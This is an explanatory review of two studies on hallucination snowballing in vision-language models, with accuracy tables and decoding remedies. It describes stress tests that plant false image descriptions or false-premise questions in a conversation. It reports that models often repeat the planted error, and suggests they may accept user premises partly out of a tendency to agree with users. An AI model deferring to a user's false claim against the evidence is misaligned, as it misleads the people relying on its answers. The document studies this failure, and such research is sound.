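Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) built 4,973 short conversations for *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each includes a description of a picture that gets one detail wrong and is presented as the model's own. The model then answers a question about that detail. To see whether the mistake changed the answers, the researchers compared them with those the same model gave when asked the question without the conversation.

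LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.2% of the questions correctly when asked alone and 15.0% after the false description. All the open models lost at least 31 percentage points when told to answer in a word or phrase. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the study, lost only 8 to 10, and it sometimes pointed out the earlier mistake and corrected it. (It also refused about 12% of the questions asked alone, so its real loss may have been larger.)

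The length of the conversation doesn't explain the drop, because LLaVA still answered 65.4% of questions correctly after an unrelated exchange. After a correct description it reached 89.3%, well above its score with the picture alone. The 74-point gap between a false description and a correct one is weak evidence for the benefit of repair, because the question asked about the same detail that the description stated, and the model could copy the answer from the text in both cases. The experiment shows that these models trusted the text over the picture, but not that one false detail leads to errors about others.

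ChatGPT had written the false descriptions, but a smaller test used mistakes the models had made themselves. On questions the models could answer correctly when each was asked on its own, more than 59% of their answers repeated the earlier mistake.

Zhong and colleagues then tried to make the models rely less on the conversation. Their method computes two sets of scores for the next token, one with the conversation so far and one with only the picture and the current question, and mixes them:

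$$z = \alpha \, z_{\text{picture and question}} + (1 - \alpha) \, z_{\text{whole conversation}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises when the picture makes a large difference to the answer. This weighting raised LLaVA's accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%, recovering about a third of the loss. Simply telling the model to answer from the picture lowered its accuracy slightly, to 13.4%.

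### Six turns with a false premise

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *FoE*, used longer conversations and newer models. It tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations of six turns each. In the first two turns, the user asks about objects and details in a picture. In the third, the user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why an animal is running when there is no animal. The user refers back to the false detail with a word like "it" in the fourth turn, and asks the model to draw a conclusion from it in the fifth. In the last turn, the user asks the model to look closely at the picture again.

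GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3 to 5 all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05% | 61.25% | 59.45% | 65.15% | 76.35% | 36.95% |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60% | 69.25% | 63.95% | 62.55% | 78.25% | 41.70% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 46.70% | 51.85% | 49.35% | 77.80% | 23.25% |
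| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25% | 50.95% | 24.25% | 10.60% | 74.40% | 3.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95% | 56.95% | 26.70% | 9.35% | 69.35% | 4.15% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 33.10% | 0.00% |

The models performed about equally well on the first turn but very differently by the fifth. Reasoning before answering may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough, because Gemini 2.5 Flash can do that too.

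We can use the last column to estimate how often a model recovered by itself. GPT-5 was right at turn 5 in 49.35% of the conversations, but right at all of turns 3 to 5 in only 23.25%. In the other 26.1%, it answered turn 5 correctly after getting turn 3 or 4 wrong. That is 34% to 49% of the conversations in which it got at least one of those two turns wrong. The exact share depends on how often it was right at both turns 3 and 4, which the table doesn't give. The same calculation gives 45% to 70% for Kimi K2.5, 8% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% to 7% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

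Some models often recovered from a false premise within a turn or two, and others almost never did. Correcting the first error would probably help Kimi K2.5 less than it would help Qwen3-VL-32B.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from the earlier turns. The questions change from turn to turn, and those at turns 4 and 5 are built around the false premise, so a model might get them wrong even without the earlier conversation. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out one of the first two turns, but to find out, they would need to ask the turn 5 questions alone, as Zhong and colleagues did with their own questions. Because the user supplies the false premise, a model may also accept it partly out of a tendency to agree with users.

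Accuracy rose sharply in every model at turn 6, when the user told the model to look again. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models had not lost the information in the picture, but they say this turn doesn't measure unaided recovery because of the user's prompt. The rise still suggests that a model can return to the evidence even if nobody identifies the false claim or removes it from the conversation. Some of the rise may come from easier questions at turn 6, since 9 of the 11 models did better then than at turn 1.

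The remedies had very little effect. Jiang and colleagues' method mixes scores, as Zhong and colleagues' method does, and feeds details of the picture back into the network when the model is uncertain. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%, a gain of seven conversations out of 2,000. The largest gain at any turn, in either model they tried, was 2.15 percentage points.

The older method recovered about a third of LLaVA's losses in the two-turn test but left the same model at 0.50% at turn 5. If the earlier conversation were the main cause of the errors, relying on it less should have helped. The errors more likely occur because the current question repeats or depends on the false premise, and correcting the model's earlier answers would not remove that premise from the question.
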